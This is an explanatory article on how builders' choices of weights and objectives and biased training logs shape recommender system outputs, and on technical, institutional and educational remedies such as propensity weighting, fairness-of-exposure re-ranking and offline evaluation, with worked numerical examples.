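# Remedies for designer values and dataset bias in recommender systems

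## How designers' choices and biased data shape recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each. Recommenders fill social media feeds, suggest products in online shops, queue songs and films on streaming services, and show applicants job openings. Most work without a search query, so a person who opens an app sees items the software has already chosen. The forerunners of these systems date from the early 1990s. GroupLens, a 1994 system for filtering online news, compared users' past ratings on the assumption that people who had agreed before would probably agree again, and much of the field still relies on that assumption.

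Designer values and dataset bias both help determine what a recommender shows its users, who chose neither. Designer values are the judgements about what matters that a recommender's builders put into its objective, weights, filters or defaults. Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the recorded behaviour a model trains on and the preferences, or the people, that the record is supposed to represent. Engineers, lawmakers and teachers have all proposed remedies for one or the other, and which of these can work depends a good deal on where in the system the problem starts.

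### The pipeline

Large recommenders mostly follow the same sequence: candidate selection, prediction, scoring, re-ranking, then logging and retraining.

Recommender systems first select a set of candidates because running a large model over every available item would take too long. *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2023) reports that this step cuts millions of YouTube videos down to hundreds. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the equivalent step on X (formerly Twitter), which published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. For each request to the "For You" timeline, the software gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. The share given to strangers reflects the designers' values. Dataset bias also enters at this step, because the software finds strangers' posts partly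 through records of who engages with whom, and authors with few recorded engagements are hard to find that way.

A prediction model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. X's 2023 model took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and output a separate probability for each possible action, such as a reply, a repost (then called a retweet), a like or a complaint. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a model that predicts likes, comments and shares along with "long dwell", which means that the member stays on a post beyond a set time. Most of the harm from dataset bias occurs at this stage, because the model learns its probabilities from records of past behavior. Designers also choose which actions the model predicts. A platform can log likes automatically,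 but it can't predict whether a reader will still be glad of a post a week later unless it asks people.

The scoring formula turns the probabilities into one number per item. In its plain form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted response, and each w is the weight the platform gives that response. Li and Gao distinguish these predictions from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of what each response is worth.

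Re-ranking reorders the scored list to serve some further goal. LinkedIn applies what its engineers call additional business logic at this stage. YouTube has a policy of limiting recommendations for videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as promotions of miracle cures. A platform can carry out such a policy through re-ranking or by filtering candidates earlier. Platforms can also build adjustments into the scoring formula itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four.

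Finally, the platform logs what it showed and what people did, and trains the next model on that log. LinkedIn first trains its ranking model on three weeks of feed data, then updates it daily.

X replaced its prediction model in 2026 with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to X, the new system still draws posts from followed accounts and from a wider pool, predicts engagement with each, and ranks them all by a weighted combination of these predictions.

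### What the weights do

Take two posts competing for one slot, and let a like count 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Post B ranks higher when a reply has a weight of 10, Post A ranks higher when it has a weight of 2, and the two tie at 6. The predictions stay the same and only the designer's weights differ. More data or a more accurate model would not help determine the right weight, because the weight is not an estimate of anything.

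X's real weights have changed in the same way. The 2023 release set a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. Early reports differed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 reposts. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already revised the file once since the release, which may explain the mismatch. In August 2026 the company published new values, which Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* as about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 4 for a follow, with a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5. A reply was then worth ten likes, the middle ratio in the table, so Post B would have kept its lead after the cut. Platforms revise these numbers often, which is why Twitter stored its formula outside the main code,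 and the August figures may not apply later.

*Baseline and Incremental*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Meta, describes how an automated search sets the weights for the Instagram feed. The search tests weights on live traffic and keeps those that do best on a few "north-star" metrics. Across Meta's apps, the core measures of visits and retention are sessions and daily active users. Designers' values therefore enter Instagram's feed through the choice of target metrics rather than the individual weights. Because the search tunes all the weights jointly, it could offset a change to a single weight by adjusting the others if the target stayed the same.

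Recommendations also depend on whose interests the target serves. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) presents DualRec, which has one ranker for users and another for content creators. The two rankers predict similar responses but usually weight them differently.

Li and Gao's results suggest that the weights matter less across a whole feed than they do for the hand-picked pair in the table. They rebuilt X's ranker, calibrated a simulation on a collection of 40 million election-related posts from 2024, and tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weights among replies, reposts, likes and quotes. In 1,489 of those, the resulting order correlated at 0.95 or better with the order under the published weights. For X's August 2026 weights, the correlation was 0.995. This is compatible with the worked example, because positive weights can change the order of two posts only when each beats the other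 on at least one predicted response. The real feed could well be more sensitive to the weights, since the rebuilt ranker was much simpler than X's, with 18 input features and four predicted actions.

Changing the structure of the formula had a larger effect. Li and Gao tried a rule that scales down a post's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. The share of simulated exposure going to posts that link to low-credibility websites fell by about 8 percent at the stricter settings. That rule also reflects a designer's values, and it is contestable because it rests on the assumption that people who reply have thought about what they read.

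### How the record misleads

Exposure bias arises because people can respond only to items the system showed them. If a streaming service never offers a viewer opera, the viewer's record will contain no response to it, and a model that treats missing responses as lack of interest will predict that the viewer doesn't want opera. A standard statistical correction is propensity weighting, which weights each recorded response by the inverse of its probability of being recorded.

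Position bias is the extra response an item gets because of its place on the screen. A post at the top of a feed gets likes that it would not get in tenth place. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports strong position bias in 161,669 likes and 41,138 reposts. Raw response rates by position can overstate this bias, because when a feed places better recommendations first, some of the gap between top and bottom comes from the quality of the recommendations.

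Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' interests warrant. For example, a listener who mostly plays obscure jazz keeps getting chart hits.

A group is under-represented when it supplies too few of the records for the model to serve it well, or appears in them only in certain roles. If most past applicants for engineering posts on a job site were men, a model trained on those applications may learn to send such openings to men. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) warn that a recommender for job advertisements may discriminate if its builders ignore how openings are distributed across legally protected groups. Items can also have too few records. The DualRec engineers handled rarely seen items that lacked training samples by hiding the item's identity in some training examples, which forced the model to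 learn from the item's other features.

The word "warrant" in the definition of popularity bias calls for a judgement, and practitioners disagree about it. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking things, which means that much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit and would be about as high for any other post. Most published methods remove such a baseline as contamination. Chen and colleagues keep it, arguing that a habitual liker's likes are real engagement and that a post nearly everyone loves deserves to spread. They leave the raw prediction in the formula and add a second, separately weighted term for the amount by which a post exceeds the baseline. Designers then choose how much popularity should count when they set the weights. On this account, part of what researchers call dataset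 bias is a question about designer values that no statistical test of the data will answer.

### The feedback loop

Recommendations influence what users do, and the system is then trained on that behaviour. This feedback loop can turn a small chance difference into a lasting one.

Suppose two posts are equally good, and any reader has a 10 percent chance of liking either. The system shows one of them 1,000 times and the other 10 times. The first gets around 100 likes, while the second has about a 35 percent chance of getting none (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If it gets none, a model that relies on observed rates will predict that nobody likes the second post, and the system will stop showing it and so collect no new data that could correct the error. Real models reduce this effect by using information from similar items, as DualRec does, but the bias remains in the same direction.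 Rieder and colleagues point to a 2019 paper in which YouTube's engineers worked on a version of this problem, where heavily recommended videos gather more views, which earn them more recommendations.

The feedback loop also makes the effect of a design change hard to predict from the design alone. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. A higher score means a post is shown more often, which changes the number of responses and, in turn, later scores. The final effect differs by user and by post, and only a live experiment would reveal it.

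Over time, the loop mixes designer values with dataset bias. If a reply counts 10, the platform shows posts like B, people respond to them, and the next model has plenty of evidence about posts like B and little about posts like A. The designers' choice of weights has then become exposure bias in the data, and resetting the weights does not remove it. Narayanan goes further in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that data matters much more than code: two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Narayanan offers this as a general rule, without measurements. If the rule holds, a company could replace its whole ranking model and keep most of the old skew.

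### Where the values come from

The argument that designers build values into technology belongs to value-sensitive design, a branch of engineering research whose researchers ask builders to consider the values of everyone a technology affects. Stray and colleagues apply this approach to recommenders. They define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The stakeholders they consider are users, content producers, the platform, and people who never use the service but are affected by it.

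The central argument is that a recommender optimises some set of metrics, and a person has to specify them. Banning bad content does not remove this need. A news recommender should not promote false stories, but that rule does not determine which of the thousands of true ones to put first. Likewise, anyone who says that a feed should not optimise for engagement needs to say what it should optimise for instead. Designers also cannot simply add up everything good, because values conflict. Inferring that a user may have a disease could lead to useful early help, but it also invades the user's privacy.

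If this is right, a remedy should change the objective, the weights and the filters, as well as the process for deciding who has a say in them. Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values with help from a survey and workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups.

Rieder and colleagues accept that technical systems carry their makers' commitments, but argue that some of what a recommender favours emerges from its interaction with its users and the rest of its environment. YouTube's staff define the targets, but the outputs also depend on what billions of people upload, watch and write in comments. The best example Rieder and colleagues give is radical political content in YouTube's recommendations. Its presence could reflect the company's politics, or the company might have had no view and left ranking to user behaviour, which happened to reward divisive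 videos. They think it is exceedingly difficult to tell whose values are at work in such a case, and that reading the code would not settle the question.

On this view, recommendations depend on the training data, the interface, the advertising business that funds the service, the law and users' habits as well as the formula, so a remedy can target any of these. A remedy that works at launch may become less effective as creators and audiences adapt, so somebody has to keep measuring the live system.

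The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to disentangle a recommender's effects from what people create, consume and share across several platforms. Rieder and colleagues suppose that YouTube's engineers know broadly how their system behaves, so leaving a pattern alone is a kind of decision. The remaining disagreement is practical: whether a better objective would bring most of the improvement, or whether the system's surroundings would counteract it. Li and Gao's simulation cannot help answer this because it keeps its users fixed and never retrains its model, which leaves out the coupling between users and model that Rieder and colleagues have in mind. Experiments on live platforms can help if they run long enough for people to adapt.

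### Three families of remedy and a ladder of outcomes

Technical remedies change the data, the model, the formula or the final order of the list. Institutional remedies change the rules a recommender operates under, through company policy, outside audits, court rulings or legal duties. Educational remedies teach people how the software selects content and how to influence it, without changing the software itself. If the coupling view is even partly right, teaching can in principle change the output too, because users' behaviour is one of the inputs. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a predicted "not interested" response weighed heavily, so users who knew this could improve their own feeds by taking a little time to mark what they did not want.

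Studies of these remedies measure very different outcomes, and it helps to order them from the easiest to observe to the one people actually care about.

| Rung | What a study measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge or model metric | What people understand, or how the model performs on stored data | Score on a quiz about feeds; error in predicting withheld clicks |
| Exposure | What people see | Share of a feed that comes from little-known musicians |
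| Attitudes and behaviour | What people think and do afterwards | Warmth toward the other political party; time spent in the app |
| Harm | Damage to a person, a group or a society | A job that a qualified applicant loses; a depression that gets worse |

Changing what a recommender shows people does not guarantee a change in what they believe. YouTube has said that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos fell by more than half in the United States after it began limiting them. Rieder and colleagues quote this statement but call the company's language strategically vague. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures exposure and does not show whether anyone came to believe fewer false cures. Li and Gao cite a 2023 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues that directly tested whether changing exposure changes attitudes. Reducing the amount of like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds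 did not measurably change their attitudes.

How directly a gap in exposure leads to harm also varies by domain. Readers' existing beliefs, their friends and other news all limit the damage a political post can do, and most posts probably do none. But an applicant who never sees a job opening cannot apply for it, so a gap in exposure to job openings leads to harm much more directly.

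## What theory and simulation say about correcting biased data

A platform that knows how likely each person was to see an item can use propensity weighting to correct its log for exposure bias without collecting new data. Statisticians already used the method in surveys and medical research when *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommenders, comparing a recommendation to a drug. A doctor sees how a patient responds to one drug but not how the patient would have responded to another, and a platform doesn't see how a person would have responded to the items it did not show.

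### How propensity weighting works

Suppose an item pleases 90 percent of 500 fans of a genre and 10 percent of 500 other users. If everyone saw it, 450 fans and 50 others would like it, so the true rate is 50 percent. The recommender shows it to fans with probability 0.8 and to others with probability 0.1. On average, 400 fans see it and 360 of them like it, while 50 others see it and 5 like it. The log then holds 365 likes in 450 responses, or 81 percent.

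Inverse propensity weighting divides each like by its propensity, or chance of entering the log. A fan's like counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25. A non-fan's like counts as 1/0.1, or 10, because only one in ten of the non-fans who would like the item saw it.

(360/0.8 + 5/0.1) / 1000 = (450 + 50) / 1000 = 50%

The general proof is short. Let yᵢ be the response person i would give, pᵢ the probability that the log records it, and oᵢ a marker that is 1 if the log does record it and 0 otherwise. The estimate for N people is

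(1/N) × Σ oᵢyᵢ/pᵢ

The average value of oᵢ is pᵢ, so the average value of oᵢyᵢ/pᵢ is yᵢ, and the average of the whole estimate is the true rate. Statisticians call the estimate "unbiased" because it is right on average over many possible logs, though the estimate from any single log can be wrong.

The same proof works if yᵢ is a model's prediction error instead of a like, so engineers can use the weights to train and compare models. Schnabel and colleagues checked this in a simulation where they knew every film rating and revealed 5 percent of them, mostly high ones. The plain average of the visible errors made the worse of two predictors look better. The weighted average matched the true errors. Weighting also improved predictions on recorded ratings of songs and coats.

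### Where the weights fail

Propensity weighting cannot estimate how much a group would like an item it never sees. If the recommender shows the item only to fans, the formula gives 450/1000, or 45 percent, because it counts the other 500 people as not liking it. A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people and gives 90 percent, which is the fans' rate. The true figure could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent, and the log cannot narrow that range. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every propensity is above zero. A recommender that always shows only the highest-scoring items violates this assumption, because all other items have a propensity of zero.

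Very small propensities make the estimate unstable. Suppose each of the 500 others sees the item with probability 0.002, so that about one of them does. A like from that person counts as 500 likes. About nine logs in ten contain no such like, and the estimate is near 45 percent. Most of the rest contain one, and the estimate is about 95 percent. The estimates still average 50 percent over many logs, but the platform has only one log.

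Engineers can limit these jumps by clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.05, no like counts as more than 20 likes. The estimate then stays close to the wrong value, 45 percent.

Platforms also often have to estimate the propensities, because users themselves choose much of what they watch and rate. Moderate errors in these estimates do limited damage. If the platform believes that others see the item with probability 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the estimate falls to 47.5 percent, which is still much closer to the truth than 81 percent. Schnabel and colleagues argue that estimated propensities don't need to be perfect, only better than assuming that every response was equally likely to be logged.

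The later doubly robust estimator adds a second safeguard. It predicts everyone's response with a model, then uses the weighted log to correct the predictions. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 90 percent of fans would like the item, but wrongly predicts that 20 percent of others would. These predictions imply 550 likes. Among the 50 others who saw the item, the model predicted 10 likes but the log shows 5. Dividing this shortfall of 5 by their propensity of 0.1 gives a correction of 50, which reduces the total to the correct 500. If the predictions are right and the propensities wrong, the result is also right, because on average there is no shortfall to correct.

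Hidden factors can bias both methods. Suppose 100 of the 500 others have a friend who recommended the item. They come across it with probability 0.3, and 30 percent of them would like it. The other 400 come across it with probability 0.05, and 5 percent would like it. The averages for the whole group are still 0.1 and 10 percent, but the log now holds 10 likes from the group instead of 5, and weighting them by 1/0.1 gives an overall rate of 55 percent. This is wrong even though the propensity is correct for the group as a whole, because the people most likely to come across the item are also the most likely to like it. *PUID* (2026), a paper on such hidden factors, states the general result that both estimators are biased even when the platform's propensities and guesses are accurate given everything it can observe.

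Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that a platform has all the information that went into its past recommendations, so it can in principle adjust for all of it. That seems right for what the system showed, but it is less convincing for ratings that users volunteer, since the platform may know nothing about the friend.

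*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a partial fix that trains the model against the worst propensities within a preset range, though someone has to choose the range. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proposes another, which adds a small number of randomly collected ratings to the training itself. It shows that using these ratings only to tune the propensity model leaves the bias in place. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called the evaluation of propensities for exposure bias an open problem, and it still looks open.

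### What random exposure buys and costs

If a platform chooses at random who sees an item, it knows the exact propensities (each person's probability of being shown the item), it can keep them above zero, and no hidden factor can have influenced them. But people then see items they probably won't like.

In the running example, suppose the recommender shows the item only to the fan group, except for a lottery that shows it to 5 percent of the others. The lottery adds 25 showings, of which 22 or 23 go to people who don't like the item, and the estimate of the overall rate is typically off by about three percentage points. A 1 percent lottery reaches only four or five people who don't like the item, but the typical error rises to about seven points.

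Real platforms randomise only a small share of what they show. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) reports that Bing Ads randomised the choice of advertisements and the page layout on less than 1 percent of live traffic, because doing so made the experience much worse for users. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes a less disruptive method used on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. This produced 1,186,059 random showings, or about 156 per video, which is enough to estimate a video's general appeal but gives little information about which users would enjoy it.

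The lottery also doesn't need to give every item the same chance. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a week of data collection in which a search engine always kept its top candidate and admitted each of the others with a probability that rose with its score. Users still got the best result, and the data still suited propensity weighting, which only requires that the chances be known.

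*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that adding novelty starts to worsen the experience sooner for users with short histories than for those with long ones. Giving every user the same amount of random exploration may therefore be hardest on newcomers, the users the platform most needs to learn about.

*PIE* (2023) measures the downside and the benefit of exploration in a video recommender separately by dividing users into four groups. One group sees exploratory videos, but its model learns nothing from them, which isolates the downside. Another sees none of these videos, but its model learns from other people's responses to them, which isolates the benefit of the data. A third group gets both the videos and the learning, and the fourth gets neither.

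### Guaranteed shares of exposure

Ranking people by accurate predictions can still distribute attention very unevenly. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a site that ranks six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's relevance score is the share of employers who would find that applicant relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Under a standard formula for how attention falls with rank, the men get 64.5 percent of the exposure and the women get 35.5 percent. The average woman therefore gets 45 percent less exposure than the average man, though her relevance score is only 0.03 lower.

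Fairness-aware re-ranking treats this as an optimisation problem. Let uᵢ be the relevance of item i, vⱼ the attention that position j receives, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that the system puts item i in position j. The system then chooses the probabilities that

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢPᵢⱼvⱼ

subject to Σ(i in g) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ ≥ s(g) × Σⱼvⱼ for every group g

The first line is the total relevance that users receive. The second guarantees each group g a minimum share s(g) of all exposure. Two other conditions ensure that each item fills one position and each position holds one item. The problem is linear in the probabilities, so standard software solves it quickly. The system then draws each ranking at random from the solution.

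For the six applicants, tossing a coin to decide whether the men or the women are listed first gives each group half the exposure. This lowers total relevance by about 0.6 percent, and the optimal solution loses no more than that. The loss is small here because the applicants are so similar in relevance.

Different fairness aims can conflict. Suppose two groups are the same size, with average relevance of 0.8 and 0.4. Equal exposure gives each group half. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) instead aims for exposure in proportion to merit, defined as relevance, which would give the groups two thirds and one third. No ranking satisfies both aims, and choosing between them is a value judgement. Platforms also usually estimate relevance from the biased log, so under the proportional rule, a group whose relevance is underestimated gets too small a share.

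Fairness to items can also conflict with fairness to users. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) measure each user's benefit relative to getting their best possible item, and each item's benefit relative to being shown to everyone. With two items, if half the users love one and half love the other, giving everyone their favourite is ideal for both users and items. If all users prefer the same item, showing the other one makes users lose almost as much as that item gains. They prove that, for two groups with opposite tastes, fairness to items harms users less as the groups get closer to equal size.

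They also prove that guaranteeing exposure to every item can hurt users whose tastes the platform does not know. In the worst case, the system gives these users the items that people like least overall, even when it is also designed to protect its worst-off user. The damage does not show up in the system's estimates, so adding another term for user fairness cannot repair it. In their prototype for recommending academic preprints, though, item guarantees did not make things worse for such users on average.

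The effect of an exposure rule also depends on whether it applies to each user's list or across all users. If two users have opposite tastes in two items, showing each user their favourite first gives the items equal exposure overall. A rule that requires equal exposure within each list would put the less-liked item first half the time without increasing either item's total exposure. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that such cases exist, which is a good reason to count exposure across all users.

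### Whether a correction lasts

A corrected recommender produces a new log, which is used to train the next model. Most studies don't test the effects of this retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on stored data without updating the model. Its own systematic review screened 347 records and found 24 studies that tested a bias remedy over repeated rounds, 22 of them about recommenders. Of these 24 studies, 14 used only simulation, seven used only live tests, and three used both. Seven of the 24 measured both fairness and performance.

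The review classifies these studies but does not pool their effects, so it gives no average for how long a correction lasts. It shows that 17 of the 24 remedies change how the model trains or predicts. Unlike a one-time cleaning of the dataset, these remedies can act again at every retraining.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) comes closest to simulating a one-off correction. It starts with an unbiased model, which is the best a single correction could achieve. It assumes that a positive decision makes a positive response 20 percent more likely and a negative decision makes it 20 percent less likely. Each new model is then trained on these shifted responses as if they were people's real interests. Prediction errors for the two simulated groups drift away from zero and settle at about 0.2 and −0.2 after roughly 10,000 steps. The correction does not last, but the final error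 is about the size of the assumed effect.

Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a "People you may know" feature to test a rule applied at every step. Of the 1,000 simulated members, 65 percent belonged to a majority group whose members began with about 30 percent more connections than minority members. Without the rule, that advantage grew to about 60 percent over 2,500 steps. The rule gave both groups equal exposure per member, which cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5 to 66.3 percent, close to its share of the population. The gap in connections still grew, though more slowly, and the average minority member ended up with only about two more connections than without the rule.

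The rule failed to close the gap because majority members asked for recommendations more often and were more likely to connect with someone the system suggested. A second rule equalised the expected number of connections from being recommended. It came close to that target, but majority members still gained 68.7 percent of new connections once the simulation also counted the people who had asked for the suggestions.

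Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler network that grows by one member at a time, in which the minority's long-run share of connections does not depend on the starting network. The effect of equalising everyone's connections once would therefore eventually disappear in this model. Permanently changing the recommendations would shift the long-run share, though usually not all the way to parity.

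Other simulations have had more hopeful results. Akpinar and colleagues cite one of music recommendation in which repeated re-ranking for gender fairness gradually led the underlying recommender to make fairer suggestions by itself. The results may differ because simulated listeners mostly play what they hear about, so fairer recommendations lead to fairer listening data, whereas simulated members of a social network respond according to the connections they already have, and equal exposure cannot quickly remove the advantage those connections give.

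These results therefore depend heavily on the assumptions made about users. In the early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), people have fixed tastes that they know only partly, and they choose by combining that knowledge with an item's rank. The recommender therefore cannot change their tastes. Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025), in *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, assume that any debiasing step improves recommendations, so their finding that debiasing helps follows partly from that assumption. They have also not yet calibrated their model to real shopping data.

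Even the direction of an effect can depend on what researchers compare. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) finds that a simulated shop's recommender broadens what each customer buys while concentrating total demand on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that the variety in each person's consumption shrinks over time under every recommender it tests, as long as people keep following recommendations at a fixed rate. The two results may be compatible, because the second simulation separates the starting level of variety from the trend over time, and the rate of following mainly affects the starting level. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes that no fairness intervention helps everywhere, and that the right one depends on the system's feedback structure. Current evidence favors continuous correction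 over a single correction, but simulations cannot establish how large its effect would be in practice.

### Correct predictions of clicks are still predictions of clicks

If all of these corrections worked and the platform knew exactly how likely every user was to click on every item, it would be better at maximising clicks. In the running example, propensity weighting correctly estimates that 50 percent of people would respond to the item, but it doesn't measure whether they would be glad they had.

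*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how large that difference can be. It opens with a party guest who has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or would rather have the bowl out of reach. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as the real ones. The model assumes that the platform is trying to make users happy, so the result does not depend on a conflict over profit.

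A session has two phases. In the first, the considered side still wants to continue, with probability q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v to the user and takes up time worth W. In the second phase the considered side has had enough, but each item hooks the impulsive side with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the phases gives

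session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
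| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The last two rows look identical in a log of session lengths, although one set of users gains nothing and the other gains three times as much as at the start. If the platform pushes p slightly above 0.8, users quit and sessions drop from 6 items to none. Better propensities would not help, because the log already records the behaviour accurately.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. When the two aims diverge, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of tutorials when one short video would be enough.

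Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a standard model of choice in which, if a is the total appeal of the recommended items, the chance that the user picks something is a/(1 + a) and the expected benefit is ln(1 + a). A bland selection with an appeal of 1 for everyone gets more engagement than a niche one with an appeal of 9 for half the users and almost none for the rest, 50 percent to 45. But the niche selection gives more benefit on average, 1.15 against 0.69. The chance of a click can't exceed 100 percent, so delighting a user adds little to a click objective.

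How widely the argument about impulsive users applies depends on several assumptions. The assumption that users lose interest suddenly doesn't matter much, since Kleinberg and colleagues got similar behaviour with a gradual loss. The assumption that users can forecast their own benefit matters more, because users who can do so quit when the benefit falls below zero. At p = 0.9, the average session would last 11 items and leave the user 5 units worse off, and someone who misjudged this would keep coming back. The model also holds users and content fixed, so it leaves out habits, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major role in overuse.

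It is also debatable whether people's considered preferences should always override their impulses. The model assigns no value to anything a person watches on impulse. If each of those extra items brought enough enjoyment to make up for the time spent on it, the loss would disappear. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more modestly that quick emotional reactions are over-represented in behavioural data, so models trained on it mostly learn what people react to. This argument doesn't depend on settling whether considered preferences should prevail.

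The model also treats users as passive, but real users can resist the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who strategically withhold engagement. If tempting content holds a user for 10 items and the content the user wants holds them for 4, the user has to turn down the tempting content more than 60 percent of the time before the algorithm does better by offering what they want. Users can therefore correct the objective themselves, but doing so takes the most effort for those with the least self-control.

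There is little direct evidence for the model. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. That fits the model, but it could also mean that the content simply makes people feel bad, and the experiments did not measure moreishness.

Under the model, a platform could test for moreish content by asking people after a session whether they are glad of the time they spent. If satisfaction keeps falling as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish, and the platform should rely less on engagement. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to check when engagement is trustworthy. People also choose whether to answer, so a platform would again need propensity weighting to use the responses.

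## Tests on recorded data: rebalancing, re-ranking and fine-tuning

Much of the published evidence on remedies for dataset bias comes from offline tests, which use stored records instead of live users. Researchers hide part of each user's history, train a recommender on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. They then repeat the test with the remedy and compare accuracy and the gaps between groups. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) describes offline testing as the dominant method in academic research. Companies use it to choose which models to try on real users.

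### What the tests measure

Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, ran a typical test on MovieLens-1M, a public set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. They counted ratings of four or five stars as likes and kept the 4,995 users who had at least 22. For each user, they hid the most recent like, gave the recommender ten earlier ones, and asked it for ten films. Three of their measures matter most here:

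HR@10 = users whose hidden film is among their ten / all users tested

coverage@10 = different films recommended to anyone / all films in the catalogue

group gap = | HR@10 for group A − HR@10 for group B |

HR@10 stands for "hit rate at 10". The study's main model had a hit rate of 12.47 percent, so it found the hidden film for about 623 users. Its lists together included 1,859 of the 3,883 films, a coverage of 47.88 percent, and its hit rates for men and women differed by 0.45 percentage points. Recommendations can be good despite a low hit rate, because the test counts only one film out of thousands as correct and the user might have enjoyed several of the others. Many studies also report nDCG, an accuracy score that gives more credit when the hidden item is near the top of the list.

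Researchers also have to decide which records to hide. If they hide a random sample, the model trains on events that happened after the ones it is tested on, which no live system can do. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that recent work recommends a single cut-off date for all users.

### Why a biased test can favour a biased model

The hidden records come from the same log as the training records, so they have the same biases. Suppose a viewer would like ten famous films and ten obscure ones equally, but the test data contain half of the famous films and only one in twenty of the obscure ones. A recommender that lists the ten famous films gets five hits on average, while one that lists the ten obscure films gets 0.5, even though the viewer would be equally happy with either list. This happens because researchers commonly treat any item missing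 from the test data as irrelevant, a practice that *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) identifies as a source of systematic bias. Choosing the hidden records at random doesn't help, because if the log is full of popular items, a random sample of it will be too.

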